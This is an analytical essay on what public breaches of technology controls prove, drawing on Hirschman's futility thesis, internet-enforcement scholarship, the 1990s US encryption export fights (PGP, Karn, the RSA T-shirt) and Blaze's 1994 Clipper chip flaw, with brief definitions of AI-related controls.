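# Staged demonstrations that a technology control cannot be enforced, and what they prove

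## What a technology control does and what a demonstration can test

In 2013 an American group fired a pistol that it had made almost entirely on a 3D printer, then put the design files online to argue that gun control had become unworkable. Opponents of technology controls have staged similar breaches since the 1990s, over encryption, copy protection and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Almost everyone accepts that the breaches happened, but people disagree about what they prove, and in particular about whether a control that someone has beaten in public is useless or just imperfect, as most laws are.

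A technology control is a law, licence rule or built-in restriction that limits who can obtain or use a technology. Examples include export licences for encryption software and the scrambling that stops people copying a film disc. A staged demonstration is a public breach of a control, carried out to make a point about that control. Smuggling restricted goods for profit also breaches a control, but it is not a staged demonstration because the smuggler hopes to keep it secret.

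Enforceability is how far a control reduces or delays violations by its target population, or makes them harder or more expensive. The target population is the people or organisations whose behaviour the control is meant to change. Enforceability is a matter of degree, so speed limits are enforceable even though drivers break them every day. It is also separate from whether the control is a good idea, because a government can enforce a bad rule very well. A successful demonstration is an existence proof, which is evidence that somebody can do something at least once. It does not show how often people can do it, or which people can.

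Four kinds of control matter most for AI. Chip export rules require sellers to get a government licence before they ship the most advanced AI chips to certain buyers or countries. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Both controls are part of compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run it. Under restricted access, a company keeps a model on its own servers and chooses who may use it. The company usually adds safeguards, which are training and filters that make the model refuse or block harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. Finally, companies try to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a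 copy can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. This last control does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

These controls apply to very different groups. A compute threshold applies to a small number of rich companies, while the safeguards on a public chatbot have to hold against anyone with an internet connection. The same kind of demonstration can therefore be strong evidence that one control is unenforceable and weak evidence that another is.

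### The futility argument

In the 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, later expanded into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the standard arguments against reform into three types. The perversity thesis is that a reform brings about the opposite of its intended effect. The jeopardy thesis is that it endangers an earlier, more valuable gain. The futility thesis is that it comes to nothing: any apparent change is "surface, facade, cosmetic", and the deep structures of society stay as they were. Looking back on the book in The American Prospect, Hirschman described futility as the belief that social engineering is "powerless to alter the natural order of things".

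People who argue that a technology control cannot be enforced usually point to some fact about the technology, such as that files can be copied for free, that knowledge spreads, or that clever people find ways around locks. An obvious way to support this argument is to break the control while others watch.

Critics of a given control often make all three of Hirschman's arguments together, but a staged breach bears only on futility, the claim that the control will have no effect. Someone who warns that chip export rules will push the excluded country to build its own chip industry is making a perversity argument, and someone who objects that encryption rules threaten free speech is making a jeopardy argument. Either could be right, but a demonstration that one person got round the rule would do little to confirm it. Hirschman pointed out that it is hard to argue both that a measure will be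 sharply counterproductive and that it will have no effect, and he thought that different critics generally made the two cases. The political theorist Richard Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, reads the later book as describing a sequence in which opponents start with futility, then turn to perversity or jeopardy once the reform visibly has an effect.

Naming an argument does not refute it. Hirschman added in a footnote to the lecture that "reactionaries" are not the only people who argue futility and perversity, since any group out of power will use these arguments against whatever those in power propose. In the book he also accepted that well-meant measures sometimes backfire, but he objected that critics report such failures far more often than they occur.

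Hirschman studied the historical record of Law 200, a 1936 Colombian land law intended to turn tenants into owners, and concluded that it had achieved a good deal of its aim. He judged most local accounts badly unfair for claiming that the law did the reverse because landlords evicted tenants before it could protect them. Hirschman also cites a 1986 Brookings Institution study, which found that cars had become much safer over twenty years, with the largest gains between 1966 and 1974, when the federal safety rules came in. These gains came even though some drivers responded to the rules by driving more dangerously, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that they would.

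Both of these are perversity cases, but they also show why it is hard to judge any control by its failures. Evictions and crashes caused by drivers who felt too safe can be observed, but tenants who kept their land and collisions that never happened leave almost no trace. The problem is acute for technology controls, because the news covers breaches but not the people who looked into a violation and gave up.

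Shorten criticises Hirschman for treating political rhetoric as if it consisted only of reasoning. Classical writers also recognised appeals to emotion and to the speaker's character and credentials. The criticism seems to apply to staged demonstrations. A person holding a working plastic pistol has an authority that an essayist with the same opinion lacks, and some of the event's force comes from that authority and from the spectacle. Neither is evidence of how many other people could do the same.

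### Imperfect controls that work

In the 1990s, many people believed that governments could not regulate the internet at all, and lawyers argued at length over whether trying was futile. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lawrence Lessig (1999) began his reply with an everyday example, the control that keeps children from buying pornography in physical shops. Laws, social disapproval and prices together make it "hard, not impossible" for a child to buy. A child could put on a false moustache or walk on stilts, but costumes cost money and fool few shopkeepers. Lessig concluded that, on balance, the rules are effective.

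Lessig's second reply challenged the idea that the internet has a natural order. People who thought the internet could not be regulated assumed that its design was fixed or that governments could not influence it, and he denied both. The design depends on code, meaning software and hardware, and code can change. Even if nobody can regulate a particular version of the internet, that does not make every version impossible to regulate. On this view, a demonstration tests a control within one technical arrangement, and the people who run the control may respond by changing that arrangement.

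Lessig also listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture (of which code is the online form). A staged breach usually defeats only one of them. Somebody who gets past a software lock may still face the law, the price of the equipment and an employer's disapproval. But Lessig's own example shows the limits of his reply, because the control in it did fail under the arrangement then in place. Websites could not easily tell a child from an adult, and age checks were so costly that the US Supreme Court found the attempt to require them unconstitutional.

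Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu made the empirical case for enforcement in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), a book that Orin Kerr summarises and criticises in *Enforcing Law Online* (2007). One of their nine examples is the French case against Yahoo. French law forbids offering Nazi goods for sale, and in 2000 people in France could see them on Yahoo's auction site. Yahoo told the court that it could not block French users without removing the auctions worldwide. The judge ordered it to take all necessary measures regardless, and Yahoo, which had assets in France that the authorities could seize, pulled the auctions. Goldsmith and Wu also describe services that estimate an internet user's location. At their best, these identified the right country 99 percent of the time, although a determined user could defeat them fairly easily. Governments also press search engines and credit card companies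 to block certain transactions, and Goldsmith and Wu found that most people never bother with the workarounds.

Kerr thought Goldsmith and Wu had refuted the claim that law is wholly unenforceable online. But he also thought they had chosen their cases well, and he showed how easily another author could use different cases to argue the opposite. For example, US federal prosecutors charged 94 defendants under the main computer crime statute in 2004, when outsiders were attacking practically every machine on the network. Internet gambling was illegal in every US state, yet Americans were supporting some two thousand gambling sites with revenues of about $6 billion. Selected examples of enforcement succeeding or failing therefore prove little about how well it works overall.

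What Kerr wanted was some account of when enforcement works, and he proposed four factors.

His first factor is who is being regulated. Businesses are easier to find than individuals and have more to lose, and the general public is easier to influence than a dedicated few. The second is how much compliance the law needs. Copyright law can work with modest compliance, because artists and publishers only have to sell enough copies to make the work worthwhile. Chinese internet censorship needs much more, since it fails if millions of people get round it. The third is the state of the technological contest between the two sides, which keeps shifting, so any verdict on a control holds only for the near term. The last is whether stronger enforcement is affordable and politically possible.

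Demanding censorship systems can apparently still meet their goals. Derek Bambauer (2012) observed that China blocks opposition politics pervasively and that Iran blocks nearly all pornographic sites, and he urged legal scholars to give up what he called the "myth of perfection". In his view, an imperfect control is often good enough. It is hard to know when one is, and that depends more on Kerr's second factor than on anything a demonstrator can do on a stage.

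### Experiments and displays

The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that many public tests are not experiments, even though a staged demonstration looks like one. His best-known example is a train crash.

In the 1980s Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks, and many people disliked having them go past their homes. So on 17 July 1984 the board drove a locomotive into a flask at 100 miles per hour, in front of about 2,000 invited guests and millions of television viewers (James Felton, 2026, *On July 17, 1984, Millions Of People Tuned In...*). The crash destroyed the locomotive, but the flask stayed intact and lost very little pressure. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that the public had refused to take the word of experts and had asked to see it done. He said that if this did not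 persuade people, they were "not going to be convinced by anything" (quoted in Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, 2002, *Crash!*).

Collins distinguishes experiments from public displays by what the people involved know beforehand. The people running an experiment do not know how it will come out, and afterwards other specialists argue about whether they ran it properly and what the result means. The organisers of a public display have already settled the matter to their own satisfaction, and they arrange an event that they expect to go a certain way, for an audience that cannot judge the arrangements. The audience sees how violent the crash is and assumes that the test was severe. Engineers have to judge whether the speed, angle and type of flask made it severe, because viewers cannot tell from television pictures.

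The 1984 crash fits the description of a display well. According to Felton, engineers learned little from it that they could not have learned from conventional tests, in which they drop the containers from various heights and expose them to temperatures of up to 800°C. Collins and Pinch took their details from "Operation Smash Hit", a film by the board's own Department of Information and Public Affairs.

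The board may still be right about its flasks, and Felton also reports better evidence for their safety. Public Health England estimated in 2014 that about 110,000 containers of nuclear material travelled by road each year and 1,500 by rail, and a specialist at Nuclear Waste Services says there has been no major safety incident since such transport began in the 1960s. The crash was a single trial, while this record has a large denominator, the total number of attempts against which to compare the number of successes or failures.

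A single genuine breach is enough to disprove the claim that nobody can break a control, whereas the single flask crash could not establish Marshall's general claim that flasks survive accidents. But few serious defenders of a control ever claimed that nobody could break it. A demonstrator who concludes that the control does not work goes as far beyond the evidence as Marshall did, and the audience again cannot see how much preparation, skill or luck went into the event.

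### A simple model of violation

A small piece of arithmetic from the economics of crime makes the gap easier to see. Suppose that a person violates a control when

b > c + pF

Here b is the benefit of the violation to that person, c is the money, time, skill and risk involved in getting round the control, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the size of the penalty, so pF is the expected penalty. A control can work by raising c, p or F. Export rules and technical locks mostly raise c, inspections raise p, and legislators set F.

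In an invented example, a restricted tool is worth $5,000 to a buyer. Evasion costs $3,000, and a 2 percent chance of a $50,000 fine adds an expected $1,000. The total is $4,000, so the buyer goes ahead. If suppliers start checking their customers and the cost of evasion rises to $4,500, the total becomes $5,500 and the buyer gives up, so the control has worked on this person even though evasion is still possible.

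Suppose an expert now gets round the same control in public for $200. The audience learns the value of c for one person, and even that figure probably leaves out the years the expert spent acquiring the skill. The other terms are unusual too. The demonstrator's b includes publicity, which is worth nothing to somebody who needs to stay hidden. The demonstrator may also have found a lawful way to stage the event, or may welcome a prosecution as a chance to challenge the rule in court. The ordinary buyer still faces a cost of $4,500 unless the expert also hands over the means, for instance as a program that anyone can run.

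The model concerns a single decision. To judge a control, one has to add up decisions over the whole target population, and here a second invented example is useful. Imagine that 10,000 people would commit a violation if there were no control. With the control in place, each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Violations fall from 10,000 to about 10. Yet the chance that at least one person succeeds is

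1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

or above 99.99 percent.

Whether this control succeeds depends on how the harm arises. If each violation does $1,000 of damage, the total drops from $10 million to around $10,000, and few laws do as well. If the harm comes all at once with the first breach, as when somebody publishes a secret, the same reduction barely changes the odds of harm. The control also does little when the first person to succeed can pass the violation on to everyone else, known as "break once, break everywhere", because the ten violations soon become 10,000 again.

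The table varies the invented figures.

| Would-be violators | Chance that each succeeds | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | certain (no control) | 10,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Where one breach is enough, a control that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaching keeps the overall risk to about 1 percent against ten people, but it would have to be about a thousand times tighter to do the same against 10,000. Having fewer people to stop helps with controls on things that only a few organisations could attempt, but less than it seems, because those organisations will tend to have far better odds of success than 1 in 1,000.

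A control can also delay the first success, even if it is certain to fail eventually. If the 10,000 attempts come at a rate of 1,000 a year, the first success arrives after about one year on average. The value of that delay depends on what people do with the time.

The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of how much a demonstration proves. Suppose 10,000 people try to get past a control. If it stops nobody, somebody is sure to get through. If it stops 999 people in 1,000, the probability that somebody gets through is still 99.995 percent. A successful breach is almost equally likely in both cases, so it tells us next to nothing about whether the control is strong or worthless. It is, however, powerful evidence against the claim that the control is nearly perfect. If the control let through only one person in a million, there would have been only a 1 percent chance of a breach.

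### Five questions to ask of a demonstration

1. What exact claim did it test? "Nobody can break this control", "ordinary members of the target population cannot break it" and "it makes no difference overall" are separate claims, and one breach settles only the first.
2. How do the demonstrator's skill and resources compare with the target population's? A breach by a leading expert says little about amateurs. A breach by amateurs is bad news for a control that has to stop a government.
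3. Did it hand others the means? Publishing a working tool lowers the cost of evasion for everyone who can use it, whereas a description of the result may leave that cost about where it was.
4. Did it reach the scale and quality at which harm occurs? A pistol that survives one shot and a pistol that survives a thousand are different weapons, and training a small AI model without permission is a long way from training one of the largest.
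5. Was there a denominator or a comparison? People publicise the attempts that succeed, so the failures are usually missing from the count. A comparison, such as how the same person would have fared with no control in place, can partly make up for that.

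## Encryption code published against US export rules

Until late 1996 the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. The Arms Export Control Act required a licence to export any "defense article" on the State Department's US Munitions List. The list covered tanks, body armour and military radar, as well as software that could keep information secret.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and it can read less when foreigners use strong encryption. Government lawyers Hunger, Holder and colleagues gave this as the reason for the export rule in *Brief for the Appellees*, a court filing of the time. They also stressed that the rule was not a ban. Exporters could apply for a licence, and officials would consider the customer, the intended use and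 US foreign policy. Americans could use any encryption at home.

The export rules restricted the encryption that American programmers and companies could supply, in order to affect what foreign governments and groups used.

A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, which for 40 bits is about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in under two weeks. The same computer would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key, and it could not feasibly search every 128-bit key. For most of the 1990s, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but anything much stronger needed a full licence.

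### PGP and the printed books

Phil Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for messages and files. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. Charles Arthur reported in The Independent that the maximum sentence was 51 months in prison.

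Zimmermann consistently denied putting the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, his lawyer said he had given it to friends to pass around, and called this "a political statement". The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and would not say why. The writer Simson Garfinkel told the Associated Press (1996) that the prosecutors wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but still wanted people to be scared.

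PGP is a doubtful example of a staged demonstration, because no court established who had exported it. But it was a working tool that anyone could copy, so it is a clear case of "break once, break everywhere". Once it was on foreign servers, no licensing decision could remove it. Other programmers could still see what the investigation had put Zimmermann through.

Zimmermann's company later found a lawful way to export its code. By 1997 the export regulations exempted printed matter, so the company printed the source code of a new version of PGP as a set of books and sent them to Europe. (Source code is the text that programmers write, which a program called a compiler turns into something a computer can run.) The company had also built tools for printing code in a form that scanners could read reliably. Each book quoted the exemption on its cover, and Colin Plumb (1998), who had worked on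 the tools, recommended the exemption on a mailing list as the "safest loophole" in the rules. By the European project's own account, about 70 volunteers spent more than 1,000 hours converting more than 6,000 pages back into software, a job that only had to be done once.

### Karn's book and disk

The loophole went back to February 1994, when Phil Karn, a software engineer at the telecoms company Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and therefore outside its jurisdiction, but that this did not cover the disks available from the author.

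Karn then asked about a disk containing the code from the book. William Robinson, the official in charge, ruled that it was a defence article. Robinson's *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994) justifies the ruling on the grounds that each program on the disk had its own file and was easy to turn into working software, which was "an added value to any end-user". Karn never exported the disk. He appealed twice within the department and then sued.

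Karn ran an experiment for the court and described it under oath in the *Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*. He photocopied the book's 18 pages of code for Triple DES, a strengthened form of the US government's standard cipher, and scanned them with ordinary office equipment. The scanner made many mistakes, such as reading zeros as the letter O. Karn corrected the ones he could see and the compiler caught others, but the program still gave wrong answers. After searching for about an hour, he found the cause, a misprint in one of the book's tables of numbers. The whole job took 3.5 hours, and he concluded that this work was the only difference between the book and the disk.

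The government's lawyers used the same experiment to support their own case. They argued that Karn had contributed code to the book himself and that few people abroad had his expertise, so printed code would spread encryption less than disks would. Hal Finney (1997), a programmer who had worked on PGP, also thought that Karn's procedure was "far from a turnkey operation". In March 1996 the judge ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996). He held that it was enough that using the printed code took "greater effort and time", and he refused to examine whether the policy was wise.

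Three and a half hours of expert work is a real obstacle for an office worker who wants private email, but not for a foreign intelligence service, which can give the job to a programmer for an afternoon. The government had justified the rule by the threat from foreign intelligence targets, but the rule was least likely to stop the richest of them. Once one person had done the work and posted the result, others could use it, and Karn listed foreign internet sites that already offered much of the code.

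The government had answers to this last point. Some people had no internet access, and others might trust a disk from Karn more than a download that somebody could have tampered with. Karn evidently expected foreigners to want his disk. These points were reasonable in 1996, but the one about internet access got weaker every year.

### The program on a T-shirt

In March 1995 Adam Back, a British programmer, posted a tiny program for RSA encryption. RSA uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. If m is the message written as a number and c is the encrypted version, then

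c = m^e mod n and m = c^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The public key consists of e and n, and d is private. As a toy example, take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the owner works out 31⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4 again. Real keys use a value of n with hundreds of digits, and security depends on how hard it is to split n into its prime factors.

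RSA encryption and decryption use the same operation, so Back could fit the program into three lines of Perl code. Cook explains in *RSA munitions T-shirt* that the code uses a calculator program that comes with Unix computers to do the arithmetic. Cook also notes that Back's program implements "textbook RSA", without later refinements. It was much less useful than PGP for protecting secrets.

Back's supporters added the program to the bottom of their emails, and Joel Furr, an American, sold it on a T-shirt, as text and as a barcode. According to Software Heritage, an archive of source code, the aim was to "troll the government" and point out inconsistencies in the law. In October 1995 Raph Levien drafted a formal request for a ruling on the shirt. Levien (1995), in *Revised CJR*, describes it as mass-market software that had shipped in several hundred copies and was "machine readable as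 well as machine washable". David Merriman (1995), in *RSA T-shirt*, reports that he scanned one of the barcodes with a hand-held reader after some fiddling.

Cook writes that the shirt "was classified as munitions", but messages from the time contradict this. In a 1997 mailing-list post, Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, quoted Back as saying that the officials had never answered Levien. Back presumed they saw no good answer, because refusing would invite mockery in the press and granting permission would invite requests for bigger programs.

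*Developments in the Junger suit* (Junger, 1997) reports that in July 1997 the Commerce Department, which had by then taken over the licensing of nonmilitary encryption, told Junger's lawyers that Back's program needed an export licence. Back's reply on the same list began, "Yay! It's officially non-exportable." But the ruling covered only the program, not the shirts, and it came after nonmilitary encryption had left the Munitions List. Junger thought the shirts could be exported under the new rules because they counted as printed matter. The mistaken belief that the shirts were munitions may have started with the shirts themselves. *Munition (RSA) Tshirt Testimonial* (1995) was written by a buyer whose shirt had a warning on the back that it was a munition.

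By Back's count, about 3,000 shirts had sold by 1997 and thousands of people had exported the code, apparently without getting into trouble. The T-shirt campaign is unusual among staged breaches because there is a rough count of participants to compare with the number punished. An individual who exported the code as a protest faced an expected penalty close to zero. In *RSA in perl illegal to export* (July 1998), Back suggested that somebody export the program with "media cameras rolling" and try to get arrested.

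### Leaky rules and odd ones

The demonstrations proved one claim that people have drawn from these episodes, that code crosses borders even when the law forbids it. The government hardly disputed this. Richey observed that the president's policy existed even though encryption software was available on the internet.

Another claim is that the legal line between paper and disk was incoherent, and the rulings that Junger obtained in 1997 make it look plausible. Officials exempted some programs for the one-time pad, the only mathematically unbreakable form of encryption, but controlled Back's three lines. They also told Junger that a web page of links to strong encryption software on foreign servers was not an export, although he would have needed a licence to post such software himself. They did not explain the one-time pad decision to him. The reason may be that each message needs a new random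 key as long as the message itself, which few people will put up with.

Restricting code on disk but not on paper had a rationale, since print made the controls harder to evade. But how much harder depended on how poor scanners were, and the government knew this. Its December 1996 rules exempted printed code but reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan, as Fletcher (1999) pointed out in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The distinction seems better described as a compromise that was weakening as scanners improved than as incoherent.

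### Did the rule have any effect?

The export rules did have an effect, which is the point that matters most for enforceability. The demonstrators were individuals with strong political motives, but most people get their encryption from companies, as part of a product they bought for another reason, and companies obeyed the rules.

In the mid-1990s Netscape released its leading web browser in two versions, one with 128-bit encryption for North America and one with 40-bit encryption for everyone else. Some firms avoided the expense of two versions by selling the weak one to everybody. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the export controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it.

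In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Critics reasonably took this as proof that export-grade encryption, the weakened kind that companies could sell abroad, gave little protection. From the NSA's point of view, that weakness was the purpose of the rule. Millions of foreign users had encryption that an intelligence agency could break, even though anyone could download PGP for free.

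Engineers also built the export limits into internet standards. SSL, the protocol that secured web connections, had weak encryption settings for export. *Export of cryptography from the United States* (2023) records that the designers added matching settings when the government began to allow 56-bit ciphers and 1024-bit RSA keys.

Many servers still accepted export-grade encryption in 2015, long after the government had dropped the limits. That March, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who sat between a browser and a website could trick them into using a 512-bit RSA key, which rented computers could break in hours for about $100. At first, more than a third of websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable. Logjam, announced two months later, did the same to Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys, and about 8 percent of the million most popular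 sites were vulnerable.

These flaws are strong evidence that the export rules were not futile, since rules that nobody followed would have left no weak settings behind. They are also evidence that the rules did harm, because the weak settings endangered everyone, including American users. Hirschman's remark that the futility and harm arguments fit together badly applies here, because a critic who blames the export rules for FREAK accepts that software developers followed them.

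The rule also discouraged some individuals. Fletcher's opinion mentions a sworn statement by Junger that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rule. Whether the rule achieved its aim depends on how much useful intelligence these effects preserved, which nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say.

The best evidence on the other side is the foreign supply of encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong ciphers, so a determined foreign buyer clearly had alternatives to American software. But the survey is much weaker evidence of how many people used strong encryption, because it counted a program with a few hundred customers the same as one with a million.

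### Bernstein and Junger in court

Karn had challenged one odd distinction. Two other plaintiffs attacked the licensing system itself as a violation of free speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The department replied that he needed a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995 and won repeatedly. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the decision.

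The court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, which counted as an export. He lost in July 1998, when Gwin (1998), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that people export source code mainly for what it does, not for the ideas in it. Gwin added that the government had an interest in limiting future distribution even if foreigners could already get some encryption software. An appeals court reversed the decision in April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the constitution protects source code, and that the government would have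 to show that its rules reduced a real harm "in a direct and material way".

This was the closest any of the judges came to asking whether the control worked. None answered the question, because the appeals court sent the case back so the lower court could review the rules, which had changed three months earlier.

### Why the rules changed

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the keys. In September 1998 the administration announced that it would drop that condition for 56-bit products. Rules announced a year later took effect on 14 January 2000. They let companies sell retail products with keys of any length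 to most countries after a single government review, and let anyone publish source code online after notifying the government.

The stunts had little direct effect on the export rules. The State Department kept Karn's disk on its list after his experiment and ignored Levien's request. Junger thought the T-shirt might have influenced the 1996 exemption for printed code, but the department had already allowed the export of Karn's book in 1994. *The History of Code is Free Speech* links the publication of PGP's source code as a book to the 1996 transfer, and adds that the Commerce Department generally exempted open-source code. This merges two separate changes, since the open-source exemption came more than three years after the transfer. In July 1998 Gwin still found that almost any posting of encryption software on the internet was an export.

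The courts probably mattered more, at least for source code. The government freed published code while the Bernstein rehearing was pending, and so avoided a ruling that might have gone against it. Karn's case became moot, and he wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". He also wrote that two appeals courts had held that source code is protected speech, although one had withdrawn its opinion by then.

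Industry pressure explains the loosening of controls on finished programs better than Bernstein's court victory does. A ruling that source code is speech would not have done much for Netscape or Microsoft, which sold finished programs, and the first large concession to them came eight months before Bernstein won in the appeals court. Software companies told Congress that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and they could cite figures from the product surveys. By 1999 more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill that would have lifted most of the controls. A purpose-built machine had also cracked a 56-bit key in July 1998, which made the remaining limit harder to defend to customers.

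These causes cannot be separated cleanly, because the companies, the plaintiffs and the protesters all used each other's arguments. But without the foreign products, the companies would have had a much weaker case, and it is very unlikely that the protest T-shirt would have compensated for that.

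## The Clipper chip flaw and the machine that cracked DES

In April 1993 the US government offered companies another way to sell strong encryption abroad. They could export it freely if they built in the Clipper chip, which let the police read whatever it encrypted. Officials called this arrangement key escrow. Most of the argument over it was about trust and principle, but in demonstrations over the following years, an AT&T researcher measured how long it took to shut the police out of an escrowed device, and a civil liberties group measured what it cost to break DES, the government's standard cipher.

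The Clipper plan began in 1992, when AT&T announced a telephone device that would encrypt calls with DES, and officials worried that criminals would buy it. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement that allowed wiretapping, and AT&T agreed to use it after the government promised to buy a large number of the new phones at over $1,000 each. This account comes from *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a 2011 memoir by the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze.

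### How key escrow worked

Two Clipper devices encrypt a conversation with a session key, an 80-bit number that they agree on for that conversation. Before the receiving chip will decrypt anything, it must get a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). The block has three parts:

- the sending chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a copy of the session key, encrypted with a "unit key" that belongs to that one chip (80 bits)
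- a checksum, a short number that the chip calculates from the session key and other data (16 bits)

The chip encrypts the whole LEAF with a "family key" that all the chips share. Two government agencies each hold half of every unit key. Police with a wiretap order record the call, decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. They then ask the agencies for the two halves of that chip's unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

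No law required anyone to buy a Clipper device. The restriction was built into the chip, which gave its owner a strong secret cipher, Skipjack, but was meant to let the owner use it only by sending the police a working copy of the key. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the LEAF to check whether the session key in it was genuine and could test only the checksum.

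### Blaze's 65,536 guesses

NSA staff invited Blaze to their headquarters, gave him prototype escrow cards for computers, and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to learn what stopped people from using the cipher while withholding the key from the government, and was not trying to stage a protest.

The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session and any LEAF with a single changed bit. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender can use their own card to test random blocks until one passes. The other person's chip will then accept it, and the police will find meaningless numbers where the serial number and session key should be.

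Each test took about 38 milliseconds on the prototype, as Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, reported. The average search therefore takes

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

An earlier draft put the delay at 28 minutes, the figure officials quoted in their replies. Sixty cards working together would bring the average delay below 45 seconds.

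Blaze built a file-encryption program that used the method, and it worked like a lawful version except for the delay. The delay would matter little for email, faxes or stored files, but it ruled out ordinary phone calls, which he thought were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. He warned that his timings came from prototypes and were only a "proof of concept".

He expected the method to spread as software. Writing a modified program would take some expertise, but installing it would take almost none, and he cited pirate cable television decoders as a precedent. The attack was only partly "break once, break everywhere", because a downloaded program would save users the work of devising it, but they would still have to wait 42 minutes for each new key or buy more cards to shorten the wait.

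### "Simpler alternatives"

The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page on 2 June 1994. In *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, Markoff (1994) called the finding perhaps the most compelling criticism yet, because it meant the technology did not work as advertised. NSA officials did not dispute the flaw, but Michael Smith, the agency's director of policy, replied that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap "would most likely choose simpler alternatives".

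The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that sets federal computer standards, wrote in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that people could get around police access, for example by buying a device without escrow or by encrypting their messages a second time with something else. NIST added that the designers had always accepted that a user could defeat the police access feature with enough effort.

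In a technical fact sheet, NIST (1994) more candidly described the search as "not a formidable task" and said that the designers had fully understood the attack. They had used a 16-bit checksum because they had no room for a longer one. Equipment makers had at first opposed any checksum, since a transmission error could make a device reject a genuine LEAF. They accepted one only if the whole block stayed within 128 bits, of which the session key and serial number took up 112. The NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the computer card.

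The officials were right about the effort involved. A criminal in 1994 could download PGP for free and use it without a 42-minute wait. People who want to evade a control use the easiest method available, so finding a harder one makes little difference to how many do. Unlike PGP, Blaze's method allowed a private conversation with someone who was using an escrowed device in the normal way, which was a real but fairly specialised advantage.

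Still, this was an awkward defence of Clipper, because if simple alternatives existed, the system could catch only people who did not bother with them. The cryptographer Martin Hellman told Markoff that the government was counting on that. He gave the example of Oliver North, the White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, who was intelligent and careful about security but ignored the backup tapes that held copies of his email. Plenty of criminals are presumably no more careful than North. An experiment on a card could not show whether enough of them would have used Clipper phones, because that depended on habits and sales.

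The flaw could also be partly repaired. With a 32-bit checksum, the average search on one card would have taken about five years. Blaze suggested fitting the longer checksum into the existing block by sending only 64 bits of the session key and letting the police find the other 16 by trial and error. But he had also found easier methods that a longer checksum would not have stopped. These worked between two people who had both modified their software, and he thought they were the hardest to prevent.

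### Why Clipper failed anyway

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the escrow system. In 2011, Blaze wrote that his paper may have hastened the end of key escrow, but that the scheme would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism.

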